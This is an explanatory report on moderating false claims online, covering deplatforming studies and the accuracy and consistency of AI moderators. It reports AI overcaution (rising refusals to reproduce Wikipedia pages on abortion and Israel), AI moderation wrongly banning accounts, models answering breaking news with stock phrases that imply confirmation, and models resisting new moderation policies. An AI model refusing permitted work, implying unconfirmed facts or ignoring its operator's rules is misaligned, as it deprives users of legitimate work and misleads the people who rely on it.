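Removal doesn't depend on raters, so it may be the better choice when a note would arrive late or never. But a platform has to find a post before it can remove it, and people who want the claim can look for it elsewhere. Most of the field evidence is about anti-vaccine groups and people who repeatedly spread false claims, so it is an imperfect guide to what happens when a parent or a volunteer makes one honest mistake.

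### Facebook's vaccine removals

In December 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about Covid vaccines, along with accounts that kept posting them. In February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, examined 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used a comparative interrupted time series, projecting trends from the year before the policy forward to February 2022, comparing the projections with what happened, and then comparing the anti-vaccine pages and groups with pro-vaccine ones.

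By the end, 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups were gone. Twelve of the 102 pro-vaccine pages were also gone, some of which may have been wrongly removed. The table shows how far posts and engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions) differed from the projections, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% (−55% to −47%) | −27% (−72% to +90%) |
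| Anti-vaccine groups | −68% (−73% to −62%) | +33% (+5% to +69%) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28% (−33% to −24%) | −22% (−31% to −12%) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% (−8% to +45%) | +9% (−3% to +23%) |

If the trend had predicted 100 posts a week in the anti-vaccine groups, the groups would have produced only 32, but those 32 would have drawn a third more engagement than predicted for all 100. The result for pages is much less certain, since its interval runs from a large drop to nearly a doubling.

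Broniatowski and colleagues think the policy did not reduce demand for anti-vaccine content, so people moved to the pages and groups that remained. The odds that a post on an anti-vaccine page alleged severe reactions to Covid vaccines were also 41% higher than projected, perhaps because page owners posted new claims faster than Facebook updated its list of banned ones.

These numbers may understate how well removal worked. Covid vaccines became available in December 2020, so interest in the subject would probably have grown faster than the previous year's trend predicted. The comparison with pro-vaccine groups should correct for this, but it included only eight groups, and the rise in anti-vaccine engagement relative to them was not statistically significant. The study is therefore decent evidence that the policy didn't greatly reduce engagement in the groups, but weak evidence that the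 policy increased it.

People join an anti-vaccine group because they want to read about vaccines. The forty parents who saw the measles post came across it by chance in a neighbourhood group, and most of them wouldn't look for another copy if it were removed. Removal probably works better on an audience like this, though the Facebook study can't confirm it.

Removal can also come too late. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti et al., 2026) cites an audit of major platforms in which even moderate delays made takedowns far less effective. In the middle example, with 100,000 views still to come and no note on the way, the harm is 90 if the post stays up and 65 if the moderator removes it. Once about 28% of those views have happened, the harm still to come is below 65, so under the cost rule the moderator should leave the post up. The harm from deletion may also shrink as a post ages, which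 would move that point later.

### Banning people from Twitter

Facebook removed posts and accounts at roughly the same time, which makes their effects impossible to separate. Twitter is a clearer case of removing accounts. On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, it banned about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's.

McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied how Twitter's account bans after the January 6th riot at the US Capitol affected more than 500,000 users. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the share of posts linking to misinformation dropped sharply. The banned users could no longer post, their followers had less to reshare, and some other regular spreaders of false claims, such as followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, left voluntarily. McCabe and colleagues couldn't reliably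 estimate the size of the effect, because the riot and the news coverage of it also changed what people posted. Their data ended in February 2021.

The results of removal look worse over a longer period. In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets about Covid vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022. Twitter began removing false vaccine claims in December 2020, and in March 2021 it added a "five strikes" rule that ended in a ban.

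The most prominent American vaccine sceptics tweeted less about vaccines, relative to everyone else, than expected from earlier trends. But vaccine-sceptical communities as a whole went from producing about 25% of the tweets in the sample to about 60%, and their tweets went from getting roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. Similarly, after the January bans, the community around Trump's account shrank, while other right-wing influencers and commentators took up a larger share of the conversation.

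Broniatowski and colleagues stress that these are associations. The growth to 60% is easy to overinterpret because many people who supported vaccination probably stopped tweeting about it once they had their shots, which would raise the sceptics' share even if sceptics posted no more than before. The researchers also used Twitter's monthly counts to estimate the effects of post removals and account removals separately. They concluded that removing posts had limited effect and that banning accounts seemed counterproductive. But Twitter may have banned more accounts in months when false claims were already spreading, which could make bans look counterproductive even if they weren't.

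McCabe's result and this one can both be right. A ban can cut the flow of false links for some weeks, but over two years other accounts can take over the audience.

*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) followed 1,778 Twitter accounts whose owners had answered a survey before the riot. Right after the bans, these users shared news from more partisan sources, a shift about as large as moving from the Washington Post to HuffPost. Over the next year they drifted back towards the centre. Similar accounts on Reddit, where users saw the same news but not the same bans, showed neither change. Conservatives were less likely to remain active on Twitter, which may explain part of the later drift towards the centre.

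The case for a ban depends on how many false posts it would prevent. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, which models false stories on Twitter, found repeat spreaders with hundreds of thousands or millions of followers. Banning one of them might prevent many false posts, but banning the volunteer who announced the wrong closing time would prevent almost none, because the volunteer made a sincere mistake and doesn't intend to repeat it.

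### Where the claims go

People can take a removed claim to another platform. In the Facebook study, links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which have looser rules, became about three times as common in anti-vaccine pages and groups.

The audience usually shrinks when people move to another platform. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) examined two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites. Activity fell, but the posts became more toxic. The review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes a study of YouTube bans in which the audience on alternative platforms did not make up for the lost views.

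People who move to another platform after a ban may be unusually committed. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compared users of Gettr, a smaller rival of Twitter, who had been banned from Twitter with those who still used both. The banned users were five times as active on Gettr and more of them stayed, but the two groups posted similar content. The comparison doesn't show that a ban makes people post five times as much, because the other group could also spend time on Twitter.

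The claims don't always stay on the smaller platform, either. Buntain and Snegovaya cite research in which banned YouTube creators put their videos on BitChute and ordinary Twitter users then shared them. A platform that measures only its own posts will miss some of this spread. Researchers also have trouble measuring migration, because they can rarely match a person's accounts on two platforms. For that reason, *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reports only how much people on Voat, a Reddit lookalike, talked about migrating, and draws no conclusion about how many did.

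A ban can also attract attention. After Facebook removed the British conspiracy theorist David Icke in 2020 for repeatedly spreading false claims about Covid, mentions of him on Facebook rose by 84% in a week, according to *How can we combat online misinformation?*. Some of those mentions presumably came from people who welcomed the ban. The parent has no such following, and hardly anyone outside the neighbourhood group would notice if the measles post disappeared.

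### What the poster learns

Deleting posts can change how people behave later, at least for some kinds of rule-breaking. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one and warned their authors. The researchers compared how people behaved after posting comments just above and just below each threshold, the same method Gao and colleagues used for notes on X.

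First-time offenders whose comments narrowly avoided deletion had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the next week. Deletion cut that by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced the number of comments people wrote by 4.6, from about 13. Over four weeks, the drop in commenting faded but the drop in rule-breaking lasted, so people seem to have come back and behaved better. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment also reduced rule-breaking by other participants.

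Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone's later behaviour, perhaps because authors didn't notice. Demotion may have the same weakness.

Deletion would probably work less well on sincere errors, because someone who wrote a threat can usually guess why it disappeared, while the parent, who thinks the measles post was true and helpful, may not. Some of the improvement might also come from people learning which words to avoid, and a parent who learned to do this might write "m3asles" next time.

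Suspensions seem to do less good than deletions. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), which found that removing comments reduced later rule-breaking on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. But they also describe research on Wikipedia in which users were more likely to break the rules after a temporary ban, though nobody showed that the ban was the cause. Chuai and colleagues cite another study in which temporary bans led people to post more, and worse, content. A platform that deletes the volunteer's post should therefore be wary of automatically suspending the account.

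Deletion with a warning may deter people more than a community note does. Chuai and colleagues detected no overall change in how people posted, even after several of their posts had received notes. The comparison is very rough, because a note carries no threat of punishment and the Facebook study concerned threats and incitement.

Explaining a removal seems to help. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which people who received an explanation broke fewer rules later. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examines which explanations work, using 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. It counts users as compliant if they neither went unusually quiet nor kept getting moderated. Users complied most often after messages from bots and went quiet most often after messages from shared "modteam" accounts. Longer explanations were associated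 with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire when the violation was serious.

Bots may handle easier cases, such as a missing title tag, which would make them look more effective than they are. Every user in the data also received some message, so the study can't show what happens when people receive none. Still, an AI moderator probably doesn't need to pretend to be a person for users to consider its messages fairly.

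A sincere poster learns very little when a platform deletes a post without giving a reason. The volunteer might conclude that the platform discourages posts about voting, but would still believe that the polls close at seven and would repeat the mistake to friends who asked. The parent might take the deletion as evidence that somebody is hiding the truth about measles.

A better notice would read, "Your post said the polls close at 7 p.m. They close at 8 p.m., according to the election office. We removed it so that nobody arrives too late. We have not penalised your account." The volunteer would then know the correct time and could pass it on. The platform could also send the correction to everyone who saw the post.

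No public study seems to have randomly assigned sincere errors to removal or rebuttal and then compared what readers and authors do. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that platforms avoid such experiments because some users would see harmful posts that the platform would normally have deleted, and malicious users could exploit the gaps. These are good reasons not to experiment on the polling post on election day, but they are much weaker for the crime post, which most platforms leave up anyway.

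### Wrongful removals

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, meaning the post hadn't broken its rules. That rate is well above the share of Covid removals Meta had reversed after appeals, though the two figures cover different periods and policies.

Under the cost rule, removal in the late-note example was the better choice only if the post was at least 83% likely to be false. If one removal in ten is wrong, the average removal meets that threshold at 90%, but if two in ten are wrong, it falls short at 80%. This comparison is inexact because Meta's estimate covers all kinds of content and a post can be false without breaking any rule.

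Since then, most of the public argument has been about AI. In July 2026 the New York Times reported on people who had lost their accounts by mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

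Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the new systems, although five accounts is a very small sample. It is less comforting to users, because they can't choose which system reviews their accounts.

In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta over two mistakes involving elections. Meta had wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterms. In Brazil, it had restricted President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's advertising accounts under its fraud rules while he was running for re-election. The co-chairs asked why No Kings wasn't in Meta's "cross-check" programme, which has a person review decisions about important accounts first. They also complained that Meta publishes how many accounts it removes but not how well its election enforcement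 works.

Both cases show how a wrongful removal can do the kind of harm that removing the polling post is supposed to prevent. Restoring a protest group's account after the march, or letting a candidate advertise again after the vote, comes too late. The co-chairs don't describe either case as a dispute about a false claim, so the cases are weak evidence of how Meta judges sincere errors.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the AI systems often miss nuance and that mistakes had become harder to fix, according to Harrison Dupré. One employee said that even people who know somebody at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help, especially in a nuanced case. Employees see problems that outsiders don't, but they may hear mostly about the failures, and some have watched colleagues lose their jobs to these systems.

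Meta answered that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. A spokesman had given the same figures in July. Neither statement included the underlying error rate. If people get 15 decisions in 100 wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would mean about 13 in 100, a modest improvement. But if Meta also made 20% more removals, it would make about 4% more mistakes overall, even at the lower error rate.

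An average also doesn't show which users the mistakes affect. Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*, reviewed eight years of studies for Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, and found little evidence that platforms single out conservatives. In some studies, platforms removed more conservative content, but the conservatives also broke the rules more often. In one, conservative users shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the quality.

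The stronger evidence of unfair treatment concerned people of color, LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities and women. Macpherson's explanations include biased training data and automated systems that miss cultural context. This fits the employees' complaint about languages other than English.

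## How well AI moderators judge falsity, harm and sincerity

Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes covers all kinds of content, so it is weak evidence of how well an AI moderator judges the falsity, harm and sincerity of a particular claim. Language models judge falsity fairly well when somebody has already written down the facts, but less well when nobody has. The results on harm and sincerity are less encouraging.

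### Claims that somebody has already checked

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The paper scored the models by macro F1, which is the average of six scores, one for each rating. Each score combines the share of claims with that rating that the model found and how often the model was right when it used the rating. A perfect score is 1.

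Without web search, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason step by step before answering scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited a source. GPT-4o probably benefited from finding the published verdicts, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Its sources were mostly reliable but leaned left, which could make some readers trust a moderator less even when its verdict is right.

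When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three for 96% of the claims, so the models mostly just had to recognise the matching article and copy its rating. This is still useful for a moderator, because people often repeat old claims, such as the parent's claim that measles cannot kill.

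Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mostly out of date. Grok has since agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as they agree with each other. In *@Grok Is This True?*, the versions of Grok offered directly to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, so X's users may not have been getting the model's best answers.

However, two chatbots can easily disagree about the same post. In that study, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other called it false. *Fact-check?* found more agreement in early 2026. Perplexity's model reviewed a sample of Grok's verdicts and, where it could reach a conclusion, agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones. These figures exclude Grok's mixed verdicts, which it gave on a fifth of the posts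 it answered about.

If Perplexity were always right, Grok's "false" verdicts would be correct about 80% of the time, just below the 83% the cost rule requires for removal in the late-note example. Perplexity makes mistakes, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

A model can also reach the right verdict through reasoning that differs from a person's. In a small check, *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) found that three models correctly rejected most of a set of false scientific claims. Their reasoning matched human reasoning 64.7% of the time for GPT-5, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.8% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Unusual reasoning isn't necessarily bad, and a panel of AI judges accepted most of it in the paper's main test. But the parent is more likely to accept a correction if the reason makes sense to them.

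### New facts and breaking news

A model's training data doesn't include changes that happened after it was collected. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on such changes, and without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 24 of 103 open questions correctly. The study found that models with search can still fail to use the evidence they retrieve. It measured, for example, how often a model searched without opening any of the pages it found. A moderator that did this when checking the polling post might rely on a preview showing the previous election's hours.

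Tests with recent claims can make models look more up to date than they are. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined a benchmark built from new fact-checking articles and found that models could settle some of the claims using facts from before their training ended. For example, a model may be able to check a post from this week about a law passed in 2019 without any recent information.

People can't judge some claims either. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against pages from government, news, company and other vetted websites. They could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims, although nearly all of that 29% came with pages to read. The true share of unanswerable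 claims may be smaller, because the annotators couldn't use fact-checking sites and saw at most ten or so pages per claim. Even so, a moderator that can only answer "true" or "false" will sometimes have to guess.

All six models in the study were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on side details. The gap between the best and worst models also tripled when they had to choose the right source instead of reading a passage the researchers had picked. This fits the PolitiFact results, where finding the right article mattered more than reasoning.

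In the first hours of a breaking story, there may be no page that settles whether a claim is true. *CANDY* (2025), a test of models on Chinese misinformation, found that about 30% of their replies about breaking social news were stock phrases in the style of a news report. For example, a model might write that official institutions had emphasised the incident and that CCTV and the BBC had covered it widely. Such a reply is worse than admitting ignorance, because a human reviewer may think somebody has confirmed the story.

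The same paper found that models tend to go along with plausible errors, such as a footballer's career with one date slightly wrong. The volunteer who gave a closing time an hour too early made this kind of error.

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*, built a system that first checks whether it has enough evidence and then adjusts its method accordingly. It outperformed existing methods on recent news. This approach seems right because a model that can detect missing evidence can at least withhold a verdict.

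Professional fact-checkers can help by publishing quickly. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviewed Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and reports between 28 February and 8 April 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East. Some of the replies were accurate and cited Factnameh or other professionals, so Grok was sometimes right because a fact-checker had already checked the claim.

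An AI can also change its answer as evidence arrives. The AI note writer that misdated the Boston protest video eventually corrected itself and posted a screenshot of its mistaken note, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The correction didn't help anyone who had believed the first version and moved on.

### Harm

To judge harm, a moderator has to predict what readers will do. *CANDY* found that models didn't adapt well to different levels of risk and often missed dangerous content such as health misinformation and financial scams. Newer models may do better, but high average accuracy isn't enough if a moderator still misjudges the claims that put people in hospital.

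Tests on threats show a similar weakness. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared models with human moderators on the social network Bluesky. Models matched Bluesky's labels for rudeness 84% to 91% of the time, about as often as the human moderators matched each other. They almost never flagged a post as threatening or intolerant when all the humans considered it fine. But except for GPT-5 and one smaller OpenAI model, they much more often missed posts that all the humans considered violations.

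Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If two posts in 100 are threats, a model that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

Recognising a threat is also easier than ranking false claims by harm, because a threat's danger is usually clear from its wording. The danger of the polling post depends on the date, so a model that sees only the text can't distinguish an emergency from a minor mistake. Such rankings should be checked against the judgment of election officials and epidemiologists, since agreement with content moderators is a poor substitute.

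The cost rule can require precise estimates of harm. In the late-note example, leaving the post up cost 81 and removing it cost 65. A model that underestimated the harm per view by a fifth would put the cost of leaving the post up at 64.8 and wrongly leave it up. Probably no one, human or AI, can estimate the harm of a measles post that precisely.

Ranking posts roughly by harm is more realistic than estimating harm precisely, and it is often enough, because only posts of middling harm are close calls under the cost rule. A model that can reliably tell that a wrong poll closing time on election day is more harmful than a wrong murder figure would therefore get many decisions right.

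### Sincerity

Even a short question's sincerity can be hard to judge. People who ask Grok "is this true?" under a post usually want to know, but some are mocking the author. In *Fact-check?*, Claude classified 24.4% of these queries as rhetorical or as containing no question. Two earlier studies of questions to chatbots on X put the share of jokes at roughly 5% and 9.9%. These categories differ somewhat, but the spread suggests that a model's estimate of sincerity depends heavily on the definition.

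People disagree about intent as well. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities over five years. About one case in seven was disputed, with one moderator approving a comment and another removing it. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Brigading, where a group arrives from another community to disrupt or manipulate a discussion, was also more common among disputed cases. Both require a moderator to guess what the user is trying to do.

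The researchers then asked six language models to decide 24,000 of these cases. The best one, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without a dispute. On cases where moderators had disagreed, it scored about 0.51, roughly what guessing would achieve.

This is a harsh test because the models saw only the comment and the community's description and rules, not the thread or the user's history. Most of the communities were also political or controversial, and the last moderator's decision counted as correct even when it was a close call. So the result shows that a comment's words are often not enough to judge it by, but a model with more context might do better.

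Account history can sometimes show whether a poster is lying. If the party operative had posted the correct closing time that morning, the false one in the afternoon would almost certainly be a lie. Most histories contain no such evidence, and repeated false posts could come from either a committed believer or a liar.

A moderator could also test an author's sincerity by asking them to correct the post. Suppose it has no idea whether the author is sincere and so starts at 50%, and that 60% of honest authors would make the correction but only 20% of liars would. Among 100 honest authors and 100 liars, 80 would correct the post, and 60 of those would be honest. An author who makes the correction is therefore 75% likely to be sincere, which is above the 66% needed to leave the post up in the early-note example.

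These invented numbers depend on liars not knowing about the test. An apology is easy to fake, so more liars will apologise once they learn that doing so quickly protects their accounts. If half of the liars apologise, the chance that an apologetic user is sincere falls to 55%.

For the polling post, this hardly matters, because a liar who changes the closing time to eight has stopped misleading voters.

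### Whether different models make the same decision

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports how several vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, applied Bluesky's policy to 4,000 posts. The policy's labels cover sexual, graphic, self-harm, rude, intolerant and threatening content but not misinformation, so the study tests how models follow written rules, not how they check facts.

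On a random sample of posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of the violations, and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations. Bluesky's own system flagged no posts wrongly in that sample but found only 12% of the violations. Giving the models detailed rules, instead of just the names and definitions of the labels, roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and brought their decisions closer to those of the human annotators.

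The models usually agreed with each other. They agreed least on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but even there two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each model also made the same decision 95% to 96% of the time when the researchers gave it more or less of the policy.

The researchers also asked the models to quote the rules behind their decisions. Between them, Gemma and Qwen cited only about 60% of the policy's 177 rules. When the two models agreed on a decision, they cited much the same rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation counts for each rule. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen tended to cite the exceptions.

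The same thing could easily happen with false claims. If the parent adds that their own child got through measles without trouble, one model might cite a rule against the false claim, while another cites an exception for personal stories. Meta's moderation policies run to about 26,000 words, almost nine times the length of Bluesky's, so there are many more rules to cite. A quoted rule may not be the real cause of a decision, but it gives the author something specific to appeal against.

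Consistency between human moderators is not a very high standard to beat, as the Reddit disputes show. When a second human moderator reversed the first, the second had on average 51 days more experience. The simple bots did worse. In 93% of disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, the person restored a comment that the bot had just removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched its filter for transgender topics. Language models are very unlikely to make that mistake, so they may be fairer than the keyword filters they replace, even if they are no better than an experienced person.

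### Changes over time

A model can start treating the same text differently without announcement. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to reproduce text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages and counted how often they refused. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusals on Israel did not increase.

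In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing 20% of them, though that was only two pages. OpenAI had announced no policy change. The researchers noted that Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

Some apparent drift is randomness. GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 additional submissions, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. It never refused a page on skilled workers that was also submitted 100 times. A borderline text can therefore get a different answer on a different day even if nobody has changed the model.

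Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia page is different from removing a post, but a platform that relies on another company's model could face the same problem. Two parents who post the same claim about measles a month apart might get different decisions, even if the policy prompt hasn't changed.

### Whether a model obeys the policy

A platform can rewrite its policy prompt in minutes, but the model may not follow the new version. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's developer can give it instructions that override the platform's. The paper concludes that AI should only assist human moderators. It is an argument and contains no measurements.

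Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, measured how far two small open models followed a new policy when it conflicted with their existing habits. They took 500 health claims and worked in steps:

1. They asked the model to answer "remove" or "allow" for each claim without giving it a policy. This showed its habits.
2. They gave it a permissive policy, which allowed contested and unproven claims but still removed claims that contradicted the scientific consensus. They counted how many of its earlier removals changed to "allow".
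3. They gave it a restrictive policy, which removed anything without clear mainstream medical support and said "When in doubt, remove." They counted how many of its earlier "allow" answers changed to "remove".

Suppose the model sees ten claims and, without a policy, removes three and allows seven. Under the permissive policy, it allows two of the three it had removed, so its override success rate is 67%. Under the restrictive policy, it removes one of the seven it had allowed, a rate of 14%. The researchers call the unchanged share, 33% or 86%, "alignment inertia".

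| Model | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% of 157 removals changed | 10.2% of 343 "allow" answers changed |
| Mistral-7B | 80.0% of 310 removals changed | 67.4% of 190 "allow" answers changed |

Llama was therefore much easier to make lenient than strict. The "allow" answers it kept under the restrictive policy didn't seem borderline, since it gave them an average probability of 82.8%.

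The 10.2% figure understates how often Llama followed the policy. The two groups of claims add up to all 500, so the measure treated every claim Llama first allowed as a conflict with the restrictive policy, including true claims that the policy also allowed. It therefore counted leaving those true claims up as resistance. Among claims that the dataset labels false, Llama changed 17.2% of its "allow" answers.

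The permissive figure of 69.4% has the opposite problem, because part of it comes from a model becoming too lenient. Llama switched 60.9% of its removals of false claims to "allow", and the measure counted these switches as successes even though the policy still required it to remove debunked claims.

Llama removed only 17.2% of the false claims it had first allowed, despite an instruction to remove them. Mistral changed 82.9% of its answers in the same situation, so this is a serious weakness in Llama but not in all models. A platform could easily miss it if it checked only that the policy prompt was well written.

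Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the new policy. This raised Llama's rate under the restrictive policy from 10.2% to 45.2%, but lowered its rate under the permissive one from 69.4% to 33.1%. Mistral got worse under both. Three of these four health results are hard to interpret because the researchers had only 515 or 527 training examples instead of the planned 1,500. For the permissive policy, most of those examples were labelled "remove". The shortage doesn't affect the results in the table, which came from prompts alone.

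The problem extends beyond health to hate speech, where prompts changed between 48% and 73% of the conflicting decisions. But both models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the most capable current models may follow policies much better. The models in the Bluesky study did respond to detailed rules, though that test wasn't designed to set the rules against the models' habits.

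### What a platform can automate now

An AI moderator can probably judge the polling post without human help if it has the date and the official closing time. It can also match the measles post to existing evidence and draft an answer. For the crime post, it can check the official national count, but it must also notice from the chart that the figures cover only one city.

An AI moderator shouldn't decide alone that a claim about breaking news is false. When no reliable source exists yet, it can usefully flag the lack of evidence to a person, who may not know the answer either but can call, for example, the school or election office involved.

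A model can sort posts into broad categories of harm that people have defined in advance, though it will need checks on the most dangerous ones. Exact estimates of harm are too unreliable to decide a close case.

Sincerity is the judgment least suited to automation. A model can collect evidence, such as an earlier post with the correct closing time, but a person should decide whether to suspend someone for lying. People will often disagree about intent too, as the Reddit moderators show, so an author whose motives remain unclear should get the benefit of the doubt on the penalty, even if the post has to come down.

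## How to train and audit an AI moderator for this decision

Two parents who post the same measles claim in the same circumstances should get the same decision. Training can make this more likely, and an audit can measure how often it happens. Companies developed most of the published methods for other content, such as hate speech and adult images, so the methods need some adapting for false claims.

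### Turning the policy into questions

A rule like "remove harmful misinformation" asks a model for several judgments at once. If the answer is wrong, nobody can tell which judgment failed. A platform can instead ask for them in order:

1. Does the post make a factual claim? If it is satire or opinion, leave it alone.
2. Is the claim false, and who found that it was? Name the source and its date.
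3. What harm could the claim do, and how soon?
4. Can an answer reach the people affected before the harm does?

For the volunteer's post on election day, the model should answer that the post makes a claim, that the election office's page contradicts it, that people could lose their votes within hours, and that no note will appear in time. The moderator should then remove the post. If the volunteer had posted it three weeks earlier, the first two answers would stay the same but the last two would change, and the moderator could ask the volunteer to correct the post.

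The model should decide on a penalty separately from removal, by asking whether there is evidence that the author knew the claim was false. If there isn't, the account gets no strike. Separating the two decisions makes a model less likely to leave a wrong closing time up because the volunteer who posted it seems nice, or to suspend the volunteer because the mistake was dangerous.

Researchers at Meta already use a prompt that lists the steps of a policy and requires a separate answer to each one before the conclusion (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*). The prompt also includes the account's bio, country, follower count and recent posts. These details help a model estimate harm and look for signs of lying, but they may also reveal the user's politics.

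Exceptions need as much care as the rules. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) splits policies into single rules and records how they interact, for example when one rule overrides another. If the parent adds that their own child got through measles easily, a rule against the false claim and an exception for personal stories may both apply, and the policy has to state which takes priority. The policy should still be concise. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which concerns reports of illegal content, cites evidence that bullet points and clear sections make models more accurate and wordy prompts make them less so. Its template also requires at least one argument on each side of a decision.

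Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a way to find unclear wording in a policy before training starts. They asked a language model to reword the policy without changing its meaning. An automated system then labelled the same posts under both versions, and people reviewed only the posts whose labels differed. The researchers revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels nearly matched.

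Suppose one version reads "Remove posts that give a wrong time for voting" and the other reads "Take down posts that misinform people about when they can vote". The post "Ignore the rumour that polls close at seven" mentions a wrong time without misinforming anyone, so its labels might differ under the two versions. The policy team would then know to add an exception for corrections.

Chakrabarti and colleagues left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because a post's text often isn't enough to determine either. A platform can address the question of truth by giving the model evidence. If the model is given the election office's page, for example, it only needs to judge whether the post contradicts that page, but the platform has no comparable source for the author's intent.

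### Building the examples

Several people should label each training post, and the platform should record how they split. If seven out of ten labellers would remove a post, the label should be 70%, because a majority vote would train the model to treat a close case as a clear removal. But if some labellers disagree only because they didn't check a fact, such as when the polls close, the platform should correct them.

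Good labels are slow to produce. According to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, and expert reviewers then need a couple of months of training before they produce a few hundred labels a week. So it matters which posts they label. For one task, the researchers ran a model six times on each of 677 posts. Training it on only the 61 posts where its answers varied worked about as well as training it on all 677.

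That saves a lot of work, but it skips the posts the model always gets wrong. If those include most posts in one dialect, the platform needs to know, so the audit should include them even if they add little to training.

Matched pairs are examples that differ in one feature, and they teach a model which features should matter. Four pairs based on the polling post might look like this:

| What differs | Does the decision on the post change? | Does the penalty change? |
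|---|---|---|
| Election day, or three weeks earlier | Yes, because there is time to answer | No |
| The polls really close at 8 p.m., or at 7 p.m. | Yes, because the post is now true | No, because an honest mistake gets no strike anyway |
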